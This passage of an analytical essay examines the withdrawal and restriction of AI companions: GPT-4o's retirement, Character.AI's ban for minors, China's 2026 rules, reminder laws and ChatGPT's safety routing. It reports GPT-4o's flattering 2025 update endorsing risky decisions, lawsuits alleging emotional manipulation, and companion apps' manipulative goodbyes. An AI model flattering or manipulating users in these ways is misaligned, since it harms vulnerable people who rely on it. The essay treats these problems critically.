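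The survey is also weak evidence about GPT-4o's effects. It asked people to rate their lives before, during and after the period of stable access, and the campaign compares the improvement to that from antidepressants. Antidepressant trials randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, whereas these respondents were judging a model they were fighting to keep. The campaign adds that everyone who tried GPT-5.2 found it failed to meet their accessibility needs. That agreement probably reflects who answered the survey more than how GPT-5.2 performs.

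Still, several hundred people described what they had lost, and some mentioned practical help with a disability. OpenAI was much better placed than the campaigners to find out how common this was, because it could have surveyed a random sample of GPT-4o's users before retiring the model.

The campaign has been less careful with other people's research. In its press release, it claimed that Lai had established a "neurological" form of bereavement and proved that the uprising was mathematically predictable, but Lai measured words in posts and described the results as associations.

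### Reasons to retire the model

GPT-4o's agreeableness could be dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the excessively flattering April 2025 update within days, after the model had gone along with plainly risky decisions. Families began suing over its effects that August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that it had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Austin Gordon, whose death is the subject of one suit against OpenAI, died after the company brought the model back. If the allegations are true, the campaign's success in August contributed to harm that doesn't appear in its testimonies.

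Newer models may also be safer for someone in crisis. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested GPT-4o and two later models on the same 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and scored the replies out of ten. Empathy scores were almost identical. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 for recognising a crisis, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.2. The gap was much wider in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early exchanges and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was somewhat better at avoiding advice best left to professionals.

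The study does not show that users imagined the loss of warmth. The researchers used their own automated tool for scoring, and they tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, rather than the model most paying subscribers would have moved to. The ten scripted messages also lacked the shared history that many users missed. OpenAI acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and said it had changed later models in response. The crisis scores are the more important result because they concern a weakness that a satisfied user might never notice.

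OpenAI could also point out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. Campaigners answer that this is a share of about 800 million users, most of whom do not pay and could not select the model. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) adds that ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically for months. Both objections are fair, and the figure is weak evidence of demand among people who had a real choice.

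Even so, 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. The true number was probably lower, because not everyone uses ChatGPT every day, but it was probably still far more than the 24,000 or so who signed the main petition. Most people who used GPT-4o to the end seem not to have joined the campaign, though they may still have minded its removal.

### What the reversal taught users and companies

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 showed users that a removal could be negotiable, as Replika's reversal had two years earlier. It was the campaign's only victory. Wu's data show more posts around the final retirement in February 2026 than in August, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision, so the volume of protest cannot have decided the outcome.

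In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. People who needed the model for work complained alongside people who loved it, and the company was already defending a troubled launch. By February, OpenAI had given notice and added controls for warmth and tone, and most users had moved on from GPT-4o. The remaining protesters may have been more committed, but OpenAI had less to lose by disappointing them.

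The reversal also made the second removal harder to accept. According to the campaign, Altman said in October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and some users say they renewed subscriptions because of such assurances. When OpenAI then gave fifteen days' notice, it looked like a broken promise. Platformer had argued after the first removal that people should get at least several months' notice. By bringing the model back without saying for how long, OpenAI may also have led some users to grow more attached to a model it was likely to withdraw.

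Since then, OpenAI has usually given longer notice, but it has not kept old models in ChatGPT indefinitely. The 2026 dates below come from OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o and its *Model Release Notes*, except those for the voice modes, which come from the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

| What OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT | Announced | Last day or removal date | Notice |
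|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Standard and Advanced Voice Mode | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |

Users have also learned from the episode. Like #Keep4o's supporters, who argued for a choice of models, the organisers of the voice petition say they want OpenAI to let people choose between the two voice modes, not to stop innovating or drop the new one. In the same month, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the model's fans were in mourning and thought its replacement inferior. If people now grieve for GPT-5.6 too, GPT-4o's particular warmth cannot fully explain the attachment.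 Some of it probably comes from getting used to a model, whichever one it is, and OpenAI will face that again each time it retires one.

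## Bans by age and by law: Character.AI and China

OpenAI gave product reasons for retiring GPT-4o, while Character.AI and the Chinese government presented their restrictions as protection, especially for minors. Character.AI's ban applied only to people under 18. China's rules also bar virtual partners only for minors, but many adults lost their companions on the day the rules took effect.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

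On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, the company limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages, Fortune (2025) reported. The limit began on the day of the announcement, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The phase-out was more gradual than the first removal of GPT-4o, which came without warning, but the heaviest users lost most of their chat time on the first day. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day, five more than the new limit allowed.

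SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes a press release in which Character.AI referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that worry is justified, better filters cannot remove all of the risk, because some of it comes from the continuing relationship rather than from harmful replies.

Teenagers could still use the site to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, but they could no longer chat with them about their own lives. On 25 November, the company added Stories, a format for interactive fiction. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025) described it as an alternative to the chatbots.

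SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or some two million people, to leave the app, though they could stay and would lose only the chats. The true number of minors was probably higher, because some had given a false age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily invent the date of birth the service asked for.

The ban can only be as effective as the company's age checks. The Verge reports that the new system estimates age partly from the kinds of characters someone chats with, and Futurism reports that the company also planned to use outside verification tools. Estimating age from behaviour might misclassify an adult who likes school stories as a minor, or a 16-year-old who prefers older characters as an adult. A teenager who gets past the checks keeps the companion but may lose the protections for minors, such as the activity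 reports that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says parents can see.

### How teenagers and parents reacted

One teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that several users called the ban "absolute hell", although the researchers considered it much needed. Silberling found more mixed comments. Some teenagers were relieved, perhaps because they had wanted to stop but could not.

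Before the deadline, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children who detached from a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. This is a serious argument for tapering, but there seem to be no public figures on whether the prediction came true.

Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, said the damage was already done. She wanted proof that the company could verify users' ages, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025). The campaign group Public Citizen called the ban belated and asked Congress to keep such chatbots away from children altogether. Other child-safety advocates praised the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

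Bereaved parents and campaigners may not speak for most parents, and parents may not know much about how their children use companions. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts about AI companions in two teenagers' forums with posts in three parenting forums, and reports that the accounts differ. A parent's approval of the ban is therefore weak evidence of what a teenager gained or lost from it.

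Nobody appears to have studied what happened to the teenagers who lost access. They may have moved to another app, lied about their age, turned to a general assistant or spent more time with friends. A 15-year-old who moved to a smaller app with weaker filters could be worse off than before the ban. Character.AI is well placed to help researchers compare users slightly under 18 with users slightly over, who are much alike except that the ban applies only to the younger group. Researchers could check some months later how both groups are sleeping, feeling and getting on with friends.

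### Teenagers' own accounts of dependence

The most detailed evidence on what teenagers might lose, or escape, also comes from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that were probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers filtered 895,600 posts from 260 forums by keyword, then used a language model to identify likely teenage writers from clues such as mentions of teachers, exams or parents.

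The posts describe companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and a way to explore an identity or rehearse a relationship. They also describe dependence, avoidance of other people and trouble at school. Some companions drifted into romantic or sexual roles that the user had not wanted. Users who knew the companion was artificial could still feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation to it. Platform changes and service interruptions were among the causes of distress.

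These findings do not show how common these experiences are. The keyword filter gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the researchers told the model to look especially for dependence and difficulty stopping, so contented users were less likely to appear. The users' ages are also estimates. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

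A company can fix a character that makes unwanted sexual advances without closing chat to every minor. A ban makes most sense for a teenager who prefers a pleasant, well-behaved companion to classmates, because the company has no equally simple fix for that. But the same teenager is also likely to suffer most when the company enforces the ban.

### What China's rules prohibit and require

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described an earlier draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had initially focused on online content.

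The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the final text of the measures in full. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

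| Subject | What providers must or must not do | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Must not cater to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships | Everyone |
| Manipulation | Must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights | Everyone |
| Self-harm | Must not produce content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide | Everyone |
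| Virtual partners and relatives | Must not offer them | Minors |
| Other human-like services | Must obtain a parent's or guardian's consent | Children under 14 |
| Warnings | Must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are reading AI output, and remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Everyone |
| Emergencies | Must intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger, and alert a guardian or emergency contact | Everyone |
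| Leaving a chat | Must stop when the user asks, without trying to prolong the conversation | Everyone |
| Chat records | Must let users copy and delete them | Everyone |
| Ending a service | Must tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly | Everyone |

The rule on leaving a chat addresses the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas described in companion apps. The rule on ending a service is much weaker because it sets no minimum notice period and does not require a company to keep a companion available while users say goodbye or find a replacement.

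Companies must also assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, but regulators can also stop new registrations or shut down the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. These measures could cost a large company far more than a fine.

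### Companies went further than the text

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew their companion features on 15 July. Qwen's closed at once. Doubao users could no longer talk to their characters there. They had three months to save them and move them to Maoxiang, a sister app, before permanent deletion, scheduled for 15 October, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Tencent among the other companies that closed companion services.

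The measures bar virtual partners and relatives for minors but did not require companies to remove companions for adults. They also encourage providers to expand into areas such as company for older people. Other companion services stayed open after making adjustments. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, an app for personalised AI characters, which would make little sense if the law had banned such characters for adults. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that the rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companions, which goes further than the text of the measures.

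The timing still makes it likely that the measures prompted the closures, and the vague ban on inducing dependence gave companies reason to be cautious. City-Yuwa's translation reads most naturally as a single ban on catering to users so much that they become dependent and their relationships suffer. Sixth Tone translates it as a ban on services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", which could cover almost any companion that someone grows to love. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) support regulating these services in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, but criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for not settling which companies they bind.

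Closing the feature may also have spared companies work. Doubao is a general assistant, and without user-made companions ByteDance could argue more easily that Doubao fell under the exemption for question answering and work tools. Without the exemption, ByteDance would have had to identify minors among hundreds of millions of users, watch for signs of dependence and collect emergency contacts. It could concentrate that work on Maoxiang, which is built mainly around characters. This doesn't establish the companies' motives, but it explains how a rule that allows adult companions could still lead a company to remove them.

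Users made similar comparisons. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies about the closures on RedNote, a Chinese social network. One user argued that if the new rules explained Doubao's decision, more permissive services should have faced restrictions too. This user suspected that ByteDance wanted to push people towards Maoxiang and called for a boycott. Another replied that the comparison was unfair because Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was for role-play. Others blamed the government and compared the companies to students given too little time to finish an exam.

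For teenagers aged 14 to 17, Character.AI's voluntary ban was stricter in one respect than Chinese law. It ended all open-ended chat with characters, whereas the Chinese measures allow a 15-year-old to talk to a human-like AI that is not a virtual partner, relative or similar intimate companion. Chinese companies' decisions went well beyond the legal minimum by including adults.

### How many companions disappeared

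Nobody has published a reliable count. Stanciuc's headline refers to "millions of AI boyfriends", and Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) runs "Millions of Chinese suddenly bereft" above an Associated Press story that contains no such figure. The most recent count of Doubao's agents, its term for user-made chatbots, dates from May 2024, when it had more than 8 million of them and 26 million monthly users. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, but gives no newer count of agents.

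Doubao would have had about 118 million agents if their number had grown as fast as the number of users, but there is no reason to assume that it did, since many newcomers may never have made one. We also can't tell from the number of agents how many people lost a companion, because some users had several, others had presumably abandoned theirs, and one public character could have many devoted users. Millions of agents likely went offline, but no published evidence supports the claim that millions of people are grieving.

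### Attempts to keep a companion

*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes interviews with more than ten users. A hotpot restaurant owner in Shandong was discussing dinner with her companion, who had just asked for her beef stew. Her next reply could not be delivered, and she got a message that he had been deleted. She knew the date of the closure but had been too busy to think about it. Another woman discovered the closure three days late, when she opened the app to talk about a relative's recent death.

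Those who tried to move their companions often found it difficult. According to 姜, the platform did not let users export their conversations in bulk, so they had to select messages by hand or take screenshots. A student who had talked to the same character for 673 days could not transfer any history, because someone else had created the character and made it public. She rebuilt its personality in another app, but its replies were incoherent. In posts that Yuan and colleagues studied, one user complained that Doubao had no export option. Qwen closed its feature more abruptly, but another user said it let people save their conversations.

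It is doubtful whether selecting messages one at a time satisfies the new right to copy chat records. That right took effect the day the companions disappeared, so users could not have relied on it before then. Volunteers offered some help. Three days before the closure, a graduate student at Peking University released his export tool for free, and dozens of people commented that they had revived their agents.

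Users who saved their records could not always recover the companion they had known. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one user who felt that moving a companion was like losing a lover for a second time, and another who could still talk naturally with theirs about things they had discussed before. Running a model at home gives users more control than relying on another company's service, but some people could not do it. When someone on RedNote recommended it, one user replied that they did not own a computer.

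The news coverage may draw on a small number of people. The Associated Press and Sixth Tone each feature a 24-year-old surnamed Li who had talked to an agent for about two years. Sixth Tone and 姜 each describe a woman who had made an AI copy of a former boyfriend and had about 35,000 messages with him. Each pair of stories may describe the same person, so the stories should not all count as independent evidence.

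### Complaints and claims to digital property

Users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites, according to 姜. Some sued or threatened to sue, and many uninstalled the apps. One man bought 500 grams of fresh cow dung online and had it sent to the platform founder's address. Yuan and colleagues also found calls to contact regulators, consumer agencies and the press.

Some campaigners insisted they had no emotional dependence and were only defending their "digital intellectual property". 姜 thinks they wanted to sound rational and win support from outsiders. The law gave them another reason to deny dependence, because admitting it would have confirmed the danger the rules were meant to address. #Keep4o's supporters could speak openly about attachment and still argue about consumer rights, but in China the two arguments undermined each other.

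The property claim has some merit, because a user who spends three days adjusting a character's personality and intonation, as one of 姜's interviewees did, has created something. The measures let users copy their chat records but give them no right to the model or voice used to produce the character. Even a user who successfully claimed the text might therefore not recover what they miss.

Protesters disagreed about whom to target. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews and called people who moved there traitors. Maoxiang's users objected that this would hurt people who also had companions and had done nothing wrong. Yuan and colleagues cannot show which side most users supported, partly because 31 of the 120 posts they had selected were no longer available when they collected the discussions. Their data end on 10 August and Sixth Tone's report is dated 2 September, both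 before Doubao's scheduled deletion, so neither covers how people reacted to that second loss.

Many people in China also suspect that the measures are meant to get women to have more children, the Associated Press reports. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who was not very attached to AI herself, said the government bans any app that keeps women too engaged to give birth. There is no public evidence for this motive. The measures do not mention births or marriage, and they apply equally to men. But China has a policy of encouraging births, and rules that aim to protect users' "real relationships" were likely to arouse suspicion among people who already resented that policy.

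### The case for the rules

According to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), an official of the Cyberspace Administration acknowledged that human-like AI can be useful in education and care for older people, but also mentioned growing concern about mental well-being. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent risk. In April, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, reported harm to users' mental health and relationships.

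Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems, and pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used companions. The argument for acting early is reasonable, because research on long-term effects takes years, and by the time it is conclusive, many more people may have formed attachments that are painful to break. But this is a stronger reason to limit new relationships than to end existing ones, where breaking the attachment causes immediate harm.

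Some users' experiences support the regulators' worries about adults. A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that in November 2025 she had created a Doubao agent based on a former boyfriend she could no longer talk to. She uploaded recordings of his voice and described his background and the way he spoke. The agent let her say things she had kept to herself, and she thought of the two of them as living in a parallel universe. But she became addicted to talking to it, and it made her cling to the past. Because it was always available and more attentive than the real man, she came to value it more than her memories of him.

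If she is the similar woman in 姜's article, the effects went beyond the app. That woman's feelings for her real former boyfriend returned. She gave him two presents this year and at times wanted to run to him.

When Doubao closed the feature, Chen grieved, joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a third platform. The copies did not feel the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back. The closure ended her access to an agent that she herself considered addictive, but at least at first, she spent more effort and money than before on recreating her former boyfriend.

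董 and 汪 argue that the measures identify vulnerable people too simply, and that regulators should also consider a user's mental state. This could extend special protection to an adult like Chen without removing companions from everyone else. But to apply such a rule, a company would have to judge its users' mental health from their private conversations. Users who knew this might stop confiding in the companion, or learn to hide the signs the company looks for.

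## Warnings, reminders and cooler replies during a conversation

Some protective interventions leave a companion available but interrupt the conversation or change the replies. A notice may remind the user that the companion is not human, a more cautious model may answer a sad message, or the usual model may become more reserved. These measures are less restrictive than a ban, but users often encounter them while talking about something painful.

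### Reminder laws in New York and California

New York requires reminders for everyone who uses an AI companion, while California requires regular reminders only for minors. The table compares the final texts of New York State's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
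| Who must get regular reminders | All users | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours if the interaction continues |
| What the reminder must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and the user should take a break |
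| Notice for other users | Same as above | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human |
| Penalty | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

An earlier version of California's bill, described in an Assembly committee analysis, would have required apps to remind all users that they were talking to an AI, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Under the final version, an adult who opens an app advertised as an AI friend will probably see no notice, because no reasonable person would think a human was replying.

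New York's reminder requirement covers more people but perhaps fewer products. The law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exempts ChatGPT, no matter how many people use it as a friend.

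Few conversations last long enough to trigger the three-hour reminder. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 30 turns in the Character.AI and Replika conversations it analysed. Neither law defines a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether someone who sends a message every half hour all day should get a reminder. Most users in New York probably see only the notice at the start.

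### The dispute over reminders

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, explained the reasoning behind the reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). People know they are talking to an AI, he said, but start to react as if it were human, and a reminder interrupts the growth of that attachment. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include such notices, according to Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*

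In an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that the reminders could fail or do harm. The paper draws on earlier research and reported cases and does not include a test of reminders.

Several studies, including the pair's own research on Replika, found that people formed friendships and romances with chatbots while fully aware that they were artificial. The pair argue that if ignorance did not cause the attachment, telling users that a chatbot is artificial should not end it.

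UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports the argument that knowing they are talking to a chatbot can make people more attached to it. Campos-Castillo thinks people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them, tease them or turn a school or workplace against them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could encourage a user to reveal more and become more dependent. The law does not protect these disclosures as it protects what a patient tells a therapist.

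Reminders might also hurt. The paper describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot but also sad that it is not human. A reminder that it is not human may make someone with no one else to talk to feel lonelier. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a person might consider suicide as a way of joining the companion in its own reality.

Finally, they argue that the effect of a reminder depends on its timing. A reminder during a conversation about loneliness could be much more painful than one during a less emotional conversation. They want researchers to work out when companies should send reminders.

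Bores said that people know a chatbot is not human and get attached anyway. Laestadius similarly told Kokal that people can know this and still feel that the chatbot is "a bit sentient". The first step is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks users have been fooled, but not to Bores. A notice might still work by reminding users of what they already know.

PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which participants confided more in a chatbot introduced as a human than in one introduced as a chatbot. They also found it more comforting, although almost all of them suspected that both were chatbots. Reminding users that a companion is an AI might therefore reduce confiding, as lawmakers hope, but also reduce the comfort that users came for. The experiment tested introductions to unfamiliar chatbots, so its results may not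 apply to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

The evidence on suicide is much more limited. It includes a final message in which a young person wished to join a chatbot, and the notebooks of two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities. In *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo acknowledged to Higley (2026) that stress or mental illness could explain both the interest in shifting and the chatbot use. These cases are a reason to word reminders carefully, but they cannot show that a reminder has ever contributed to a death.

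The wording of a reminder may also affect how upsetting it is. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York requires a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law does not contain that phrase and requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Users of an app like Replika already know that, but many might be less sure that their companion feels nothing, and more upset to read it.

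### Who should deliver the reminder

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, suggests that chatbots could periodically break character and say that they are AI systems performing a role. It also suggests regularly inviting users to adjust the chatbot's personality, as players do with characters in role-playing games, to remind them that someone designed it. It warns that disclosure alone may not be enough.

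Breaking character may be a particularly bad way to deliver a reminder to someone who loves an AI companion. Laestadius said that Replika users found it especially distressing when the chatbot behaved erratically or in ways that broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal afterwards. Those were malfunctions rather than planned reminders, but users might not be able to tell the difference.

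The platform could show the message in a banner instead of having the companion say it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many users distinguish the companion from the company that runs it, so they might resent a banner without feeling that the companion had rejected them. New York's law requires a clear statement but does not specify who should appear to make it, so it allows the message to come from either the platform or the companion.

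### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned companion users to receive reminders and then measured their attachment or distress. The closest evidence comes from chatbots used for other purposes.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed public policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a disclosure of its persuasive intent, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group correctly said they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw the AI label, so the label added almost nothing to what people already knew. The disclosure of intent reduced persuasion, although only 79% of the people shown it remembered it.

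A companion reminder might likewise have more effect if it contained something the user did not know. For example, a company could disclose that it had designed its characters' goodbyes to keep people talking, if that were true. The persuasion experiment cannot show whether such a notice would weaken an attachment, because changing one's mind about a policy is very different from needing a companion less.

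Break reminders rely on design friction, which means deliberately making a product slower or less convenient so that people have time to think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews research on this approach. Prompts to consider accuracy, for example, can improve the quality of the news people share online. Such a prompt may help someone who hasn't thought about whether an article is true, but a person three hours into a conversation with a companion may already know how long it has been and still not want to stop.

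Laestadius gave Kokal two reasons why direct tests are scarce. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment on the people of most interest, because they are in emotional crisis, and the companies hold the data. Researchers could start with consenting adults who are not in crisis and randomly vary the wording and timing of the notices. They might also compare adult users in New York with those in states that require no reminders, provided the companies did not show the same notices everywhere.

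### Warning people that they may be dependent

A company that warns users about dependence must decide which users to warn. China's rules require reminders for users who show signs of excessive dependence, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond to such signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

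Because dependence is rare, even an accurate detection system would make many mistakes. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are dependent, and the system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would warn 135 dependent users and about 999 others, so roughly seven of every eight warnings would go to someone who is not dependent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find most risky conversations, but it has not published how many occur.

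Which behaviours trigger a warning matters as much as the error rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the most common behaviour linked to overreliance was treating the AI as a genuine companion. On an app sold as a friend, a warning triggered by this behaviour would reach many contented users and present the app's intended use as a sign of overreliance.

Some people would probably welcome help. In the forums that Zhu and colleagues studied, 14.9% of the categorised posts were mainly about addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships, and another 6.1% were mainly about coping strategies, reducing harm and self-help. These writers already thought they had a problem, so a warning might support a decision they had made. How a warning would affect someone who disagreed with it is much less clear.

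### How safety routing works

ChatGPT's safety routing acts on individual messages. A sensitive message may go to a more cautious model and the next message to the model the user chose, so a companion's manner can change for one reply and then return to normal.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan in September 2025 to send certain messages, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had described the trigger more broadly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics".

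The difference between those descriptions matters to companion users because acute distress is rare, but people who talk to a chatbot as a partner or friend discuss emotional topics all the time. The Decoder reported that emotional or personalised messages could trigger the switch, and that ChatGPT did not notify users when it happened. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A user who did not know to ask would notice only that the companion had suddenly started to talk differently.

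On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress as well as its reasoning model did. Sensitive messages sent to a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o would now go to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. Users waited less for a reply, but it still didn't come from the model they had selected.

Users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children and making the service worse, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. The company had given itself 120 days to improve the routing system. Some users felt that ChatGPT was treating ordinary sadness or affection as a symptom. OpenAI has not published how often the router acted on messages from people who were not in distress, so outsiders can't check how common this was.

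As a rough comparison, it estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% and of heightened attachment in 0.03%. Even if none of these overlapped, they would make up fewer than one message in a thousand. If the router acted only on such messages, most people would almost never have encountered it. People who encountered it frequently either talked about these subjects unusually often or were setting off the broader trigger that Turley described.

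### What OpenAI's results measure

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated replies in deliberately difficult conversations. The table shows the improvements OpenAI reported.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in actual use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Replies that passed an automated test, August to October |
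|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These results show that the updated model followed OpenAI's guidelines much more closely, but they don't cover the router that sent messages to it. For suicide, following the guidelines is probably valuable in itself, because a reply that withholds instructions for self-harm is safer whether or not the user likes it. For emotional reliance, the value depends on whether the guidelines are right, and clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

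In OpenAI's example of the behaviour it wants, a user tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This seems a sensible reply to a passing remark, but a user who regards the model as a partner might take it as a rejection. OpenAI has not reported whether people who received such replies saw more of their friends, confided less or moved to another service.

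OpenAI did examine user preferences in later work on recognising danger that builds up over a conversation. The model received short safety summaries as context, and in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This result is encouraging for everyday use, but it is weak evidence about companion users, whose complaints mostly concern emotional conversations.

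### Referrals to a helpline

New York and California both require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many referrals they have made each year, though that figure will not show how many people called.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, shows why some users don't call a helpline when a chatbot tells them to. Its respondents were willing to accept help, but most were very wary of getting it from people. One became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they had simply gone to sleep after the conversation.

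The researchers regard sleep as a less desirable result than seeking help, but still count it as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Referrals still have a use, since some people need a human at once. But repeating the same phone number to someone who has just explained why they will not call it is unlikely to help, and it takes up a conversation in which the chatbot might have found out what they would accept.

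### Companies' rules on reliance and lecturing

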